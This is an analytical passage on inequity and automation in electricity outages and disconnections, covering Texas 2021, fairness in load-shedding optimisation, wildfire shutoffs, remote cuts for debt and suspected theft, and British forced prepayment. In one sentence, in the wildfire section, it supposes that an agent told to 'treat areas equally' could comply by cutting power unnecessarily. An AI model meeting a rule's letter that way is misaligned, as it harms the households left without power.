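About 70% of Texans lost power at some point that week, for an average of 42 hours, according to the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity*. It attributes 65.4% of the 246 reported deaths to exposure to the cold. Researchers have since used four different kinds of data to study whether the outages were distributed unequally.

Skibell and Lee obtained outage figures for the morning of 16 February from the city utility, Austin Energy. Citywide, 43% of customers had no power, compared with 8% in the ZIP code that covers downtown and between 62% and 77% in two neighbouring ZIP codes in East Austin, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents. But in some wealthy suburbs 89% to 100% of customers had no power, and income was not a statistically significant predictor of outages across the whole service area. The figures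 cover only one morning, and the utility's circuits cross ZIP code boundaries.

Shah et al. (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used satellite images to compare the brightness of each patch of Texas, about 450 metres across, on the nights of 15 to 18 February with its usual brightness over the previous year. They discarded cloudy images and corrected for snow, which reflected so much light that the blacked-out state looked twice as bright as normal. They counted a patch as without power if it had dimmed by more than 1.6 standard deviations, a threshold they chose by matching their totals to county outage reports. They then added census data for areas that typically have fewer than 2,000 residents.

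In areas with the largest minority populations, 33% of people lost power, compared with 18% to 19% in predominantly white areas. In the raw figures, 22% to 24% of people lost power at every income level. When Shah et al. compared areas within the same county, the odds of an outage were about 1% higher for each additional 1% of minority residents and about 7.8% higher for each additional $10,000 of median income. Richer areas with large minority populations were the worst affected. Voltage sensors in Houston confirmed outages in 89% of the cells where the study's method detected one, but the method missed about a quarter of the cells that had one.

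In 2021, the Rockefeller Foundation published a similar analysis that showed a much wider gap, with about half of the people in heavily minority areas blacked out at night, compared with a tenth in mostly white areas. Its baseline was monthly composite images from the six months before the storm. The 2023 figures deserve more trust because they use nightly images and more careful cleaning.

*Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023) analysed 753 households from a July 2021 telephone survey of eight metropolitan areas. With income, housing and the severity of the freeze held constant, the estimated time without power was 58.6 hours for Black householders and 34.8 for white ones. Renters and families with children also had longer outages. Neither income nor being Hispanic made a significant difference. Respondents were recalling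 events from five months earlier, and the study could not rule out that they differed from people who didn't answer.

*Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, a study of Harris County, which includes Houston, differs from Shah et al. on income. It classed 106 of the county's 786 census tracts as badly hit because people's activity there dropped very low. Those tracts had a median household income of $40,853, against $56,429 for the county, and a median Black share of 20.4%, against 12.0%. Activity is a proxy, though, and could fall because residents left for a relative's house or because the roads were icy. The study also singles out the worst-hit places in one county, whereas Shah et al. estimated how many people lost power in each area of the state.

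The racial gap is hard to dismiss because it appears in satellite images, telephone survey answers and activity data. The evidence on income is conflicting. Nobody has established the cause of the racial gap. Austin Energy's explanation was that areas with more outages had fewer critical sites to protect, and Texas law does give such sites priority. But Shah et al. found that a critical site lowered an area's odds of an outage by about 16%, too little to account for the gap. Other possible causes include old equipment, storm damage and the local utilities' choice of feeders. Satellite images don't show whether an operator switched off a feeder or the feeder broke.

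The utilities could separate these causes but released little data. Those serving San Antonio and Houston declined to give Skibell and Lee neighbourhood figures. The chief executive of Oncor, which serves Dallas, told legislators that outages were roughly even between the city's historically Black south and white north, but gave no breakdown by ZIP code. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (2022) notes that outage data can be lost if not collected quickly and seldom exist for small areas.

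### Cutting house by house

Remote disconnect switches would also let a utility cut power to homes on exempt feeders. Suppose an exempt feeder serves a hospital that uses 1 megawatt and 800 homes that use 3 kilowatts each. When the utility cuts power by whole feeders, this one stays on. By switching off individual meters, the utility could cut up to 2.4 megawatts there while keeping the hospital on, and outages for homes across the city would be shorter. On a feeder that isn't exempt, the utility could keep power on for a person who depends on a ventilator, if it had the right address on file.

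Farmersville, a small Texas town, did something like this during the storm. Tantalus, which supplied the network, says the town rotated disconnections among its roughly 1,800 meters, all with remote switches, instead of sending crews out at night to switch off circuits. The large utilities could not have done the same. Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas, told Skibell and Lee that the utilities' systems could handle a couple of thousand shutoff requests a day, when the crisis would have needed millions. That low capacity also happened to limit how many people a mistaken command could affect, but it has probably grown since.

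Bajagain, Poudel and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Outage Management Scheme for Enabling Resilience*, simulated the same storm with rolling cuts based on smart-meter data. Their scheme made 41.8% better use of the available power than feeder cuts and left homes more comfortable. When power returns after a long outage in the cold, every heater starts at once, and the surge can exceed what the grid can supply, so the scheme reconnects homes in blocks. Eldali, Thomas and Koplin describe a related method, "surgical load management", which uses smart meters to keep power on for selected critical customers across several feeders.

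Selecting individual meters is more precise, but it requires giving the software some of the billing office's records so it can spare the right people. Nothing technical would stop the software from also ranking households by how promptly they pay.

### Ten megawatts from three areas

A program that chooses where to cut power needs a measure of how bad each cut would be. This is usually a penalty, like the price on unserved demand in the dispatch calculation but set separately for each area. If sₐ is the cut in area *a* and wₐ is the penalty per unit cut there, the program minimises Σ wₐsₐ, subject to the cuts adding up to the required amount and no area losing more than it uses.

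Suppose a utility must cut 10 megawatts from areas A, B and C, which use 6 megawatts each. The hourly penalty for each megawatt cut is $9,000 in A, $10,000 in B and $20,000 in C. To minimize the total penalty, the algorithm cuts the areas with the lowest penalties first, so A loses all 6 megawatts, B loses 4 and C loses none. The total is 6 × $9,000 + 4 × $10,000 = $94,000 an hour. If a rule caps the cut in each area at 4 megawatts, A and B lose 4 each and C loses 2, which raises the total to $36,000 + $40,000 + $40,000 = $116,000 an hour.

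| Rule | A | B | C | Penalty per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total penalty | 6 | 4 | 0 | $94,000 |
| No area loses more than 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | $116,000 |
| Equal shares | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | $130,000 |

The utility cuts 10 megawatts in every row. The extra $22,000 that the cap adds measures how much more harm the cuts do if the penalties are right. Nobody pays it, and it means little if the penalties are wrong. Lowering B's penalty by 11%, from $10,000 to $8,900, blacks out B completely while A loses 4 megawatts, even though the shortage and the people in A and B are the same. Whoever sets the penalties decides who loses power, and that may be a consultant who estimated them years earlier for another purpose.

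Penalties often come from estimates of what customers would pay to avoid an outage, or of the output a business would lose. Households with little money can't offer much, however badly they need the power. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025) compares a vulnerable consumer with a richer one and finds that ranking by willingness to pay gives the richer one more electricity. If C is a wealthy district, its $20,000 may reflect income as much as need.

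### What counts as a fair cut

Engineers have written many fairness rules into such programs, and the rules conflict with each other. Even equal treatment can mean different things. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018), which models rotating outages in Pakistan, includes one schedule that gives every zone the same number of outages and another in which every zone sheds about the same amount of power. Zones with high demand have fewer outages when all zones shed equal power. The schedule with equal numbers of outages cost 29% more than the cheapest one.

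*Fairly Wired* (2025) uses a rule called leximin, which makes the worst-off household as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. Other rules give more to people with greater need. In *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026), a simulated district with the highest score for social vulnerability stays fully served while neighbours with the lowest score absorb more of the cuts, even though the repair crews follow the same schedule. The researchers made up these scores for the test, but residents of a real district might reasonably ask who assigned theirs.

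Need can also change during an outage. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) gives each load a "criticality" between 0 and 1, sheds the lowest first, and lets the values change over time. A clinic with a four-hour battery, for instance, could start with a low value that rises steeply as the battery drains.

How a program treats vulnerable people depends on the costs and limits its designers set. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) simulated a day of shortage with two groups, one of them made up of protected customers with medical or accessibility needs. A controller that minimised cost left the protected group short by 49.72 megawatt-hours and everyone else by 26.78. With a cap on the disparity between the groups, the protected group's shortfall fell to 14.22 and the other group's rose to 62.29. The total was 76.51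 in both runs. The data were synthetic, and the first controller's costs disadvantaged the protected group by design, so the results don't show how often real systems behave that way. They do show that a controller's design can shift much of the shortfall from one group to another without changing the total, so a regulator who looks only at the total would miss the difference.

Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, put several of these ideas into one problem. It resembles the dispatch calculation, with the same limits on plants and lines, plus a penalty on every megawatt shed. If sᵢ is the share of its load that area *i* loses and N the number of areas, the program also requires that

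- sᵢ ≤ sᵢᵐᵃˣ, so that no area loses more than a set share (40% in their tests),
- sᵢ ≤ (γ/N) Σ sⱼ, so that no area loses more than γ times the average,
- |sᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ δ, so that no two areas differ by more than δ,
- Σ sᵢvᵢ ≤ ε, where vᵢ is a score for some feature of the area, such as its share of disabled residents.

Zhou and colleagues intend the last condition to make cuts independent of features such as disability, minority status and housing type, but it favours areas with high scores. Neither the cuts nor the scores can be negative, so the sum stays small only if cuts go mostly to areas with low scores. A regulator may want this, but it isn't neutral. Zhou and colleagues also warn against setting δ to zero, because perfect equality can be costly and may conflict with the other conditions, leaving no solution.

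Machine learning can speed up the calculation. Only a few of the limits affect the answer in any one case, so a neural network predicts which ones, and the computer then solves a set of linear equations instead of the whole problem. On a model grid with 73 points, solving the equations took 0.0003 seconds, not counting the time the network takes to make its prediction, while the full calculation took about 6 seconds. The network's predictions were correct 99.46% of the time for the limits that varied. A wrong prediction could produce a plan that overloads a line, so another program should check the plan before anyone uses it. The extra speed matters only for automatic responses. Entergy had 30 minutes in New Orleans in May 2025, so a six-second calculation would have been fast enough.

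Sharing cuts more fairly usually also means cutting more power in total. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) measures inequality between areas with a version of the Gini coefficient, the index economists use for incomes. It finds that spreading the cuts raises the total slightly but keeps any single place from carrying most of the risk. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026), a review, recommends that planners state this "price of fairness" openly. In the three-area example, the price was $22,000 on top of $94,000, or 23%.

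### Fire models and safety shutoffs

For safety shutoffs, utilities typically set a risk threshold and switch off every line above it (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022, *Sharing the Load*). A line's risk depends on its voltage, length and state of repair, and on local conditions such as wind, rain and how flammable the vegetation is.

California's utilities use machine-learning models to estimate fire risk. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest, combines two estimates for each small square of its territory: the probability that the forecast weather will make its equipment start a fire, and the probability that a fire starting there would become catastrophic. The models are trained on years of outages, ignitions, weather records and measurements of vegetation dryness. Multiplying the two probabilities can give results that look odd to the people affected. For example, if a windy line in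 a green valley has a 4 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire, and 2% of fires there would grow large, its risk is 1 in 12,500. A calmer line in dry hills with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire and a 20% chance of that fire growing large has a risk of 1 in 5,000, so the utility would switch off the calmer line first.

Shutoffs also keep utilities from collecting some of the evidence that would improve the models. A line without power can't start a fire, so nobody finds out whether it would have. If inspection crews find a branch across a wire, the decision was probably right. Finding no damage is less conclusive, because the forecast could have been reasonable even if the wind did no harm.

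The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) wrote its rules for shutoffs mainly between 2018 and 2021. Utilities may shut off power only as a last resort and must explain why alternatives would not have been enough. Where the weather allows, they must warn local governments and emergency services two to three days ahead and other customers one to two days ahead. They must notify customers again in the last few hours, when the power goes off and when it comes back. Within ten business days after a shutoff ends, they must report to the CPUC on the conditions, the people affected and the reasons. The CPUC enforced these rules after the large shutoffs of late 2019. In 2021 it found that the state's three big utilities had not properly weighed the harm to the public of cutting power, which a threshold based on fire risk alone leaves out.

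Kody and colleagues tested a program that chooses which lines to switch off each day to reduce both fire risk and lost power, while tracking how much each place has already lost. They simulated ten days of dangerous fire conditions in June 2021 on a model grid laid over the south-western United States, using real fire forecasts and Californian demand. Many combinations of lines remove about the same risk but black out different towns, so the outages can be spread more evenly.

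| Method | Demand not served | Fire risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Higher penalty where people have already lost power | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smallest gap between most- and least-affected places | 43.7% | 92.5% |

The result in the middle row is much more even, with one percentage point of extra outage. In the last row, the program appears to have closed the gap between places by cutting off people who could have kept their power. Kody and colleagues got better results from the same rule when they gave it less weight. The model grid is unusually robust, and real networks would offer fewer alternatives. But the failure is general, and an agent told to "treat areas equally" could also comply by cutting off power unnecessarily.

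Staff of the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications said that SB 1011, the bill that would apply to ordinary reclosers, would also cover wildfire models already in use. As introduced, the bill would require human approval of the models' outputs and 18 months of supervised testing. The staff thought these requirements could delay tools that utilities need to meet their safety obligations.

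### Data centres and other large users

Some customers use so much power that cutting off one of them can avoid cutting off a city. In the right location, a data centre campus using 500 megawatts could have supplied the whole reduction that MISO ordered around New Orleans. Many data centres have backup generators, and a company that trains AI models may be able to pause for an hour. Texas utilities moved in this direction soon after the 2021 storm by seeking interim load management programmes for non-residential customers, through CenterPoint Energy's *Revised Settlement Agreement* (2021) and its joint petition with other companies.

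In June 2025 Texas enacted Senate Bill 6, which applies mainly to customers of 75 megawatts or more. To connect after the end of 2025, these customers must have equipment that lets the utility curtail them when ERCOT orders load shedding. In an emergency, ERCOT may direct large customers with backup generators to run the generators or use less power. The law also requires ERCOT to set up a program that pays large users to reduce demand on at least a day's notice.

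These are targeted cuts, and the company knows about them before it builds, which makes the three-area problem much easier. If the problem also includes a 10-megawatt data centre that has agreed to go off for $3,000 a megawatt-hour, the cheapest solution is to take the whole cut from it for $30,000 an hour and leave A, B and C alone. The customer accepted that price, so nobody had to estimate the penalty. A household that signs up for a thermostat programme also agrees in advance, but unlike the data centre, it has no engineers, lawyers or diesel generators.

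Large users create a hazard because losing demand too fast can harm a grid. NERC has analysed many events since 2022 in which data centres and similar sites dropped off the grid unexpectedly. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) contains a draft alert, due out that May, with seven "essential actions". Grid companies do not have to take these actions, but they must report what they have done. Under the draft, operators should be able to talk directly to the sites, and planners should collect data on how quickly each site can lower or raise its use, in megawatts per minute. Software that ordered several campuses to cut their use in the same second could cause the kind of sudden loss that NERC is trying to prevent, even if every campus had fully consented.

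## How does an unpaid bill or suspected theft lead to a remote cut?

A household with an overdue bill has little say in the terms on which its utility may cut it off, unlike a large data centre in Texas. Remote switches have made each cut almost free, so the number of cuts now depends more on the utility's policy and its regulator's rules than on how many crews it employs.

### Which overdue account comes first

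A utility with more overdue accounts than crews has to rank them. It can simply start with the largest or oldest debts. A payment-risk score allows a finer ranking. In simplified form, the value to the utility of cutting off account *i* now is

vᵢ = pᵢmᵢ − c,

where pᵢ is the score, the probability that the customer will not pay, mᵢ is the further debt the account would run up before the next chance to cut it off, and c is the cost of making the cut. Suppose a household uses $150 of electricity a month and has a 30% chance of not paying. Cutting it off saves the utility an expected $45. If a crew visit costs $60, the visit isn't worth making. If a remote command costs $1, the utility comes out $44 ahead, though nothing about the household has changed.

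The formula omits the harm to the household because the utility doesn't bear it. It also doesn't distinguish customers who won't pay from those who can't. Losing a job or falling ill raises pᵢ, so an accurate score will tend to put people in trouble near the front of the queue. A utility could instead use the same ranking to decide whom to call first to offer a payment plan.

A utility can send every automated reminder and call correctly without the customer learning anything. In a case about AEP Ohio, a utility owned by American Electric Power, evidence indicated that a live person answered barely a quarter of the automated calls and that about one in seven reached neither a person nor a machine (Kowalski, *Ohio advocates say there’s still a need to knock on doors*). The rest presumably went to voicemail.

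Cutting off a prepaid account takes even fewer steps. The customer pays in advance, and the supply stops when the credit runs out. *Optimal Energy Rationing for Prepaid Electricity Customers* (2023) points out that American utilities must notify billed customers before disconnecting them, while prepaid customers can lose power automatically. Each disconnection and reconnection may cost a prepaid customer up to $75.

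Credit bureaus and software companies sell payment-risk scores to utilities, though it is hard to find out which utilities used one in 2025 or 2026, or how much it affected their decisions. Chatbots are more visible because customers talk to them, but companies seldom publish whether a chatbot can grant a payment plan or put a cut on hold. Those powers matter far more to a customer in debt than how well the chatbot answers questions.

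Texas does not require utilities to disclose how many customers they disconnect. Most Texans buy electricity from a retailer, which sends the names of customers to be disconnected to the company that owns the wires. Federal data count disconnections by wires company, so they do not show which retailers requested the most, according to *New nationwide data reveals utility specific disconnection information* from the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that promotes clean energy. If a retailer's software chose customers badly, those disconnections would be counted under the wires company, which had no part in choosing them.

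### What happened when nobody had to visit

In 2008 PG&E, California's largest utility, cut off only 37% of the customers whose debts made them eligible. According to Goodson (2010), in *The Smart Approach to Remote Disconnections*, PG&E forecast in 2009 that remote switches would let it clear the backlog and raise the share to about 85% in 2011, or 380,000 cuts. Goodson was a lawyer for The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group. PG&E also asked for money for 11 more local office staff to help the extra customers who would come in to get their power back. The ratepayer advocates inside California's utility regulator thought disconnections might triple or quadruple.

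PG&E began cutting customers off remotely in April 2009. Within about a year it had three times as many smart meters and, according to ABC7 News' *Power shutoffs increase with rise in SmartMeters*, twelve times as many remote shutoffs. That comparison exaggerates the meters' effect, because the company had only just started remote shutoffs, some of them replaced visits it would have made anyway, and there was a recession.

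*Status of Energy Utility Service Disconnections in California* (Watts-Zagha, 2011), written for the ratepayer advocates, reports that disconnections by the state's four big energy companies then fell from 758,000 in 2009 to 586,000 in 2010. PG&E was still making 62% of its disconnections remotely in September 2010, so the fall did not happen because it had stopped using the switches. In February 2010 the regulator had told the companies to offer payment plans of at least three months and to stop demanding new deposits from customers who paid late. Customers also received a record $1.8 billion in help with their bills. It is difficult to say how much each measure contributed, but together they more than offset any disconnections the switches added.

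Ohio made the opposite choice. Its rules had long required a utility to mail a warning and then give personal notice on the day of the cut. In March 2015 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio let AEP skip the personal notice for 132,000 customers with smart meters in the centre of the state, as WOSU's *Court Rules AEP Can Shut Off Delinquent Accounts Remotely* (2015) reported. The change took effect that August. The next year, according to consumer advocates whose filing Kowalski describes, the trial area had 11% of AEP Ohio's residential customers and nearly 30% of its disconnections, or about three and a half times as many cuts per customer as the rest of its territory.

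AEP didn't choose the trial area at random, and the area may have had more unpaid bills to begin with. Comparing AEP with other utilities over time avoids part of this problem. Before remote cuts began, AEP made about a third of the disconnections reported by Ohio utilities. From September 2020 to May 2021 it made nearly two thirds, while serving less than a third of these utilities' customers. Relative to the other companies' disconnections, AEP's rose nearly fourfold, from one for every two to almost two for every one.

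Ohio banned disconnections for about half of 2020 because of the pandemic, and they surged when the ban ended. The ban covered all the companies, so it can't by itself explain why AEP's share grew, though AEP may have worked through its backlog faster than the rest. The commission wrote in October 2021 that it was "not surprising" that disconnections had increased with smart meters. AEP's spokesperson said that non-payment, not meters, causes disconnections. Both can be true, since a remote switch doesn't put customers in debt but does affect how many of those in debt lose power.

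When consumer groups asked the commission to suspend and investigate the cuts, it refused on technical grounds. According to Energy News Network's *Ohio regulators dismiss pleas to investigate utility power shutoffs* (2022), the commission said the case existed "merely to serve as a public receptacle for the disconnection reports."

### Prices and company policy

WYSU's *More Ohio households lost power because of nonpayment in the last year* (2026) reports that Ohio's six regulated electric companies made 344,589 disconnections between June 2025 and May 2026. They disconnected an average of 7.7% of customers, up from between 6% and 7% in each of the three previous years. The average debt at the time of the cut rose from $495 to $558.

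Maureen Willis, Ohio's official advocate for utility customers, told WYSU that remote switching might be adding to the number of shutoffs, but the recent rise looks more like an effect of prices. *More Ohioans are getting their power shut off as energy costs surge* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Ohio's average electricity bill grew by more than 53% between June 2021 and June 2026, compared with 32% nationally. AEP had been using remote switches for a decade by then. Pennsylvania's figures also suggest a cause other than the switches. Electricity terminations there rose 14.1% from 2024 to 2025, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Terminations and Reconnections* (2026), though the state's large electric companies had mostly finished installing smart meters by then. Water terminations rose 10.5% in the same year, while gas terminations fell slightly.

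Prices don't explain the gaps between companies in the same state. In the latest year, AEP disconnected 15% of its Ohio customers, while FirstEnergy disconnected 3.6%. In early 2022, two other companies had permission to skip visits and FirstEnergy didn't. That might account for some of the difference, but Duke Energy had permission and smart meters throughout its Ohio territory, and its rate was no more than half of AEP's. FirstEnergy credits its lower rate to flexible payment plans, more outreach and wider protection for vulnerable customers. An AEP spokesperson didn't answer Kowalski's question about why its rate was so much higher.

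Disconnection rates vary even more nationally. The Energy and Policy Institute calculated that in 2024 Public Service Company of Oklahoma, which American Electric Power also owns, made 58 disconnections per 100 customers and CenterPoint in Houston made 38, counting repeat cuts to the same home. The municipal utility in Los Angeles, which banned disconnections of low-income and older customers in 2023, made 954 in 2024, or 0.07 per 100.

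The evidence suggests that once disconnection no longer requires a visit, a company can cut off every eligible customer if it wants to and its regulator allows it, but it can also keep the number low.

The visit also caught some mistakes. A lawyer at Southeast Ohio Legal Services told Kowalski about a tenant who kept their power because the AEP worker at the door discovered that the tenant had never received the notice. Sanya Carley's group at Indiana University interviewed people across the country and found that many had missed the other warnings. Utilities object that visits expose their workers to threats and dangerous animals. AEP adds that other customers have to cover unpaid bills. AES Ohio (2026) told customers with smart meters that it, too, would stop giving notice in person.

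### Who loses power

In California in 2010, 5.5% of low-income customers lost service for non-payment, compared with 2.9% of other customers. Watts-Zagha took these figures from billing records, counting every household on the state's discount rate as low-income. This count leaves out poor households that hadn't signed up, although most eligible ones had. Half of the low-income customers who lost service owed less than $315, and 33,000 did not get it back that year. Some of those households improvised dangerous ways to heat or light their homes.

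The switch doesn't seem to have caused this gap, though it may have extended it to more people. In the first five months of the year that ABC7 News covered, 46% of the customers PG&E cut off remotely were on the discount rate, compared with 28% of all its residential customers. A discount customer was therefore a little over twice as likely as any other to be cut off remotely, close to the ratio for all disconnections. Goodson's figures for September 2010 show a similarly small difference, with PG&E making 65% of its low-income disconnections remotely and 62% of its disconnections overall.

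Ohio has newer data on this, but by area instead of by household. For years the commission resisted making companies report disconnections by zip code, until a 2024 settlement required AEP to give the figures to Willis's office. The ten zip codes with the highest disconnection rates in 2023–2024 were mainly poor parts of Columbus and Canton, where people lost power over smaller debts than rural and Appalachian customers did. Rural customers took longer to get their power back, and some owed more than $4,000. Willis also told Kowalski that high-poverty areas do not always have the most disconnections.

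Several things could explain why city customers lost power over smaller debts. The city might have had more meters with switches, or a rule based on the age of the debt might have selected those customers sooner. A payment-risk score could also have ranked them higher. Without knowing how AEP chooses accounts, Willis's office can't tell which of these explanations are correct.

Race is harder to study because utilities don't usually record it, so researchers match disconnection counts to census data, as others did for the Texas blackouts. In Illinois, monthly figures by zip code show that disconnections disproportionately affect low-income and minority communities. Such a comparison can't establish whether a utility would treat two households with the same debt and payment history differently. That would take account-level data on everyone eligible for a cut, including those the utility spared.

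Health data are worse, because the federal survey gives only totals for each utility, not how many of the homes had someone who relied on medical equipment. Even a utility's own records include this only if the customer reported it. Partly for this reason, the California regulator decided in July 2010 that utilities must visit life-support customers, and those who get extra energy at the lowest rate for medical reasons, before any disconnection.

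### Suspected theft

Some customers steal electricity by bypassing or altering the meter. A remote cut for theft involves an accusation as well as a debt, and the evidence for the accusation may come from a statistical model.

A utility knows roughly how much energy it sends out and how much it bills for. The difference includes energy lost as heat in the wires, energy that faulty meters miss, and theft. Meeks, Pless and Wang (2023), in *Can Digitalization Improve Public Services?*, compared American utilities that installed smart meters at different times and found that the meters reduced total losses by 5.9%. They attribute this to better energy management, so the figure does not measure theft.

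To find possible theft, a program can compare the meter reading at a neighbourhood transformer with the total from the customers' meters it supplies. A persistent gap narrows the search to perhaps a few dozen homes. A machine-learning detector checks each home's readings for signs such as a sudden lasting drop, use far below that of similar homes, or a signal that somebody opened the meter's cover. It is trained on past inspections, in which workers recorded whether a meter had been altered. But inspectors mostly visit homes that already look suspicious or lie in districts with a bad reputation, so the training data also reflects their suspicions.

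Many innocent changes look like theft in meter readings, such as when a family goes abroad, a grown child moves out, or somebody installs solar panels or replaces an electric heater with a gas one. Because theft is rare, even a good detector can flag more innocent customers than thieves. Suppose customers have tampered with 5,000 of a utility's 1,000,000 meters, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 4,000 meters that had been tampered with and 19,900 that had not.

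| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Not tampered | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 23,900 | 976,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 23,900 flags are right, or about one in six. If the utility cut off every flagged home remotely, it would cut off 19,900 households that had done nothing wrong. In general, if a share π of meters are altered, and the detector catches a share r of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the proportion of correct flags is

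rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

At 80% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.4% for even half the flags here to be right. A manager who hears "80% detection and 2% false alarms" could easily believe that an accusation is almost certainly right.

Narrowing the search to likely areas can help more than improving the model. Suppose the transformer readings point to areas with 100,000 meters, 4,000 of them altered. The same detector would then flag 3,200 altered meters and 1,920 unaltered ones, so about 63% of its flags would be right. It would miss the 1,000 altered meters elsewhere, and because many flags would still be wrong, the method has to include inspections. At 100 visits a day, checking all 23,900 flags in the first example would take 239 working days, so a utility with remote switches would be tempted to cut customers off first and leave the innocent ones to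 complain.

The wrong person can also be accused when the theft is real, such as a tenant who moves into a flat where somebody else bypassed the meter. *Maryland Public Safety Commission approves new service termination requirements* (Michaud, 2016) reported that Maryland's 2016 rules gave local governments information to help residents whose power was cut off for theft or for using it without an active account.

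A Bulgarian electricity company treated a whole district as suspect without using an algorithm. Because it expected tampering, it put the meters in a mainly Roma neighbourhood of Dupnitsa six or seven metres above the ground, where residents could not easily read them, compared with about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the practice could amount to ethnic discrimination. A theft detector that used location could also treat a whole district as suspect, and residents would have no evidence as visible as meters on poles to support a complaint.

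### Forced prepayment in Britain

Britain has the best-documented case of energy companies using remote commands against customers in debt. Suppliers there can move a customer who owes money onto a prepayment meter, and part of each payment usually goes towards the old debt. When the credit runs out, the supply stops, which regulators call self-disconnection. No one at the supplier orders that cut, because it follows from the earlier decision to change how the customer pays.

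Suppliers could move customers to prepayment without consent in two ways. They could get a court warrant, enter the home and fit a prepayment meter, or, if the home already had a smart meter, they could switch it to prepayment mode remotely. The remote switch needs no warrant because nobody enters the home, which also means nobody sees who lives there.

In early 2023 the press reported that agents working for British Gas had forced their way into vulnerable people's homes to fit meters (Current±, *National scandal customers to be compensated following investigation into forced installations*). The energy regulator, Ofgem, opened an investigation into British Gas on 2 February, and all suppliers agreed to stop forced installations and remote switches while Ofgem reviewed the rules.

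Ofgem's *Market compliance review* (2026) gives the results for the rest of the industry except Utilita and OVO, which Ofgem moved into separate investigations. Suppliers re-examined more than 150,000 accounts and found 1,925 customers, about 1.3%, who should not have been on prepayment. One of them could pay only in cash but could not get to a shop to top up because of difficulty moving around. Suppliers had failed other customers in less serious ways.

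| Failure | Standard compensation | Customers | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong installation, switch or use of a prepayment meter | £1,000 | 1,925 | £1.63 million |
| Vulnerability not considered | £500 | 805 | £0.30 million |
| Unfair treatment | £250 | 9,933 | £2.68 million |
| Too little help with debt | £250 | 2,382 | £0.56 million |
| Faults in process, data or records | £40–60 | 30,982 | £1.87 million |

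Suppliers also wrote off £13 million of debt and gave £55 million in other support. Ofgem concluded that wrong installations were not widespread. The 1.3% figure is probably too low, though, because some suppliers had failed to record vulnerabilities that customers reported, so a later check of those records could easily have missed the same people.

Most of the wrong installations came from human error or poor quality checks, where staff ignored the procedure and nothing stopped them. Software that applied every exclusion without fail would have prevented some of these, but it would have repeated other faults on every account. Some suppliers had not made dependence on medical equipment an automatic reason to stop, although on most occasions another check caught the case. Some also set high default repayment rates when they couldn't reach a customer before a remote switch. Customers who never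 got in touch stayed on the high rate, and some may not have been able to afford to top up.

British Gas settled in May 2026, agreeing to pay £20 million into a redress fund, write off up to £70 million of vulnerable customers' debt and compensate people affected between 2018 and 2021. Ofgem found that an outside review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021 had already told managers about some of the underlying failings. The company's changes were inadequate and didn't last, and it took sufficient action only after the investigation started. Ofgem's *OVO Energy* records that OVO's case ended with £3.4 million for some of its highest-risk customers and those on its register of people who need extra help.

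Ofgem's stronger rules took effect in November 2023. Before moving a customer to prepayment without consent, a supplier must try to contact them at least ten times and make a welfare visit to the home. It may not move them if someone there is over 75 or under two, or needs a continuous supply for health reasons. It must also check every year that prepayment is still safe and practicable for each customer who has it.

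Each supplier had to pass a second independent audit before it could restart. Ofgem then collected weekly figures and reviewed a sample of cases, including call recordings and body camera footage. The first suppliers resumed in January 2024. All those in the review now have permission, but some have chosen not to use it, and British Gas has not restarted. In *Compensation for forced prepayment meter victims announced*, the campaign group Fuel Poverty Action calls for a ban on forced installations and remote switching, arguing that remote switching is dangerous and puts people off smart meters. Ofgem prefers to keep prepayment as an option, because customers with smart meters can top up from home and suppliers can see sooner when somebody is running out of credit.

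## When may a utility cut off a customer?

Britain's prepayment rules list the households on which a supplier may not force a prepayment meter. American law relies more on procedure, setting the steps a utility must take before it disconnects a customer. Those steps depend on who owns the utility, where the customer lives and why the utility wants to disconnect them. All of these rules would also apply to an AI agent in a billing office, and they would have the same gaps.

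### Notice and a chance to object

In 1972 Willie and Mary Craft moved into a house in Memphis that had once been a duplex. It still had two sets of gas and electricity meters, and the city's utility billed them on two accounts, one under Willie S. Craft and the other under Willie C. Craft. Mary Craft missed work several times to go to the utility's offices about the bills. Nobody resolved the problem, and the family lost service five times.

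The US Supreme Court decided *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* in 1978. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state may not take a person's property without due process of law. Tennessee law let a utility cut off a customer only for good cause, so the Court counted continued service as property. It then weighed the harm to the customer, the risk of a mistake and the burden that better procedures would place on the utility. The majority thought the risk of a mistake was real, "given the necessary reliance on computers".

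The Memphis utility's final notice gave a deadline for payment but no instructions for objecting. The Court held that a notice must include these instructions, and that before the utility cuts off service, the customer must have a chance to take the complaint to an employee with the power to correct the bill. An informal conversation is enough. A chatbot that could explain a bill but not change it would not meet this standard. One that could change the bill might, though the Court had human employees in mind.

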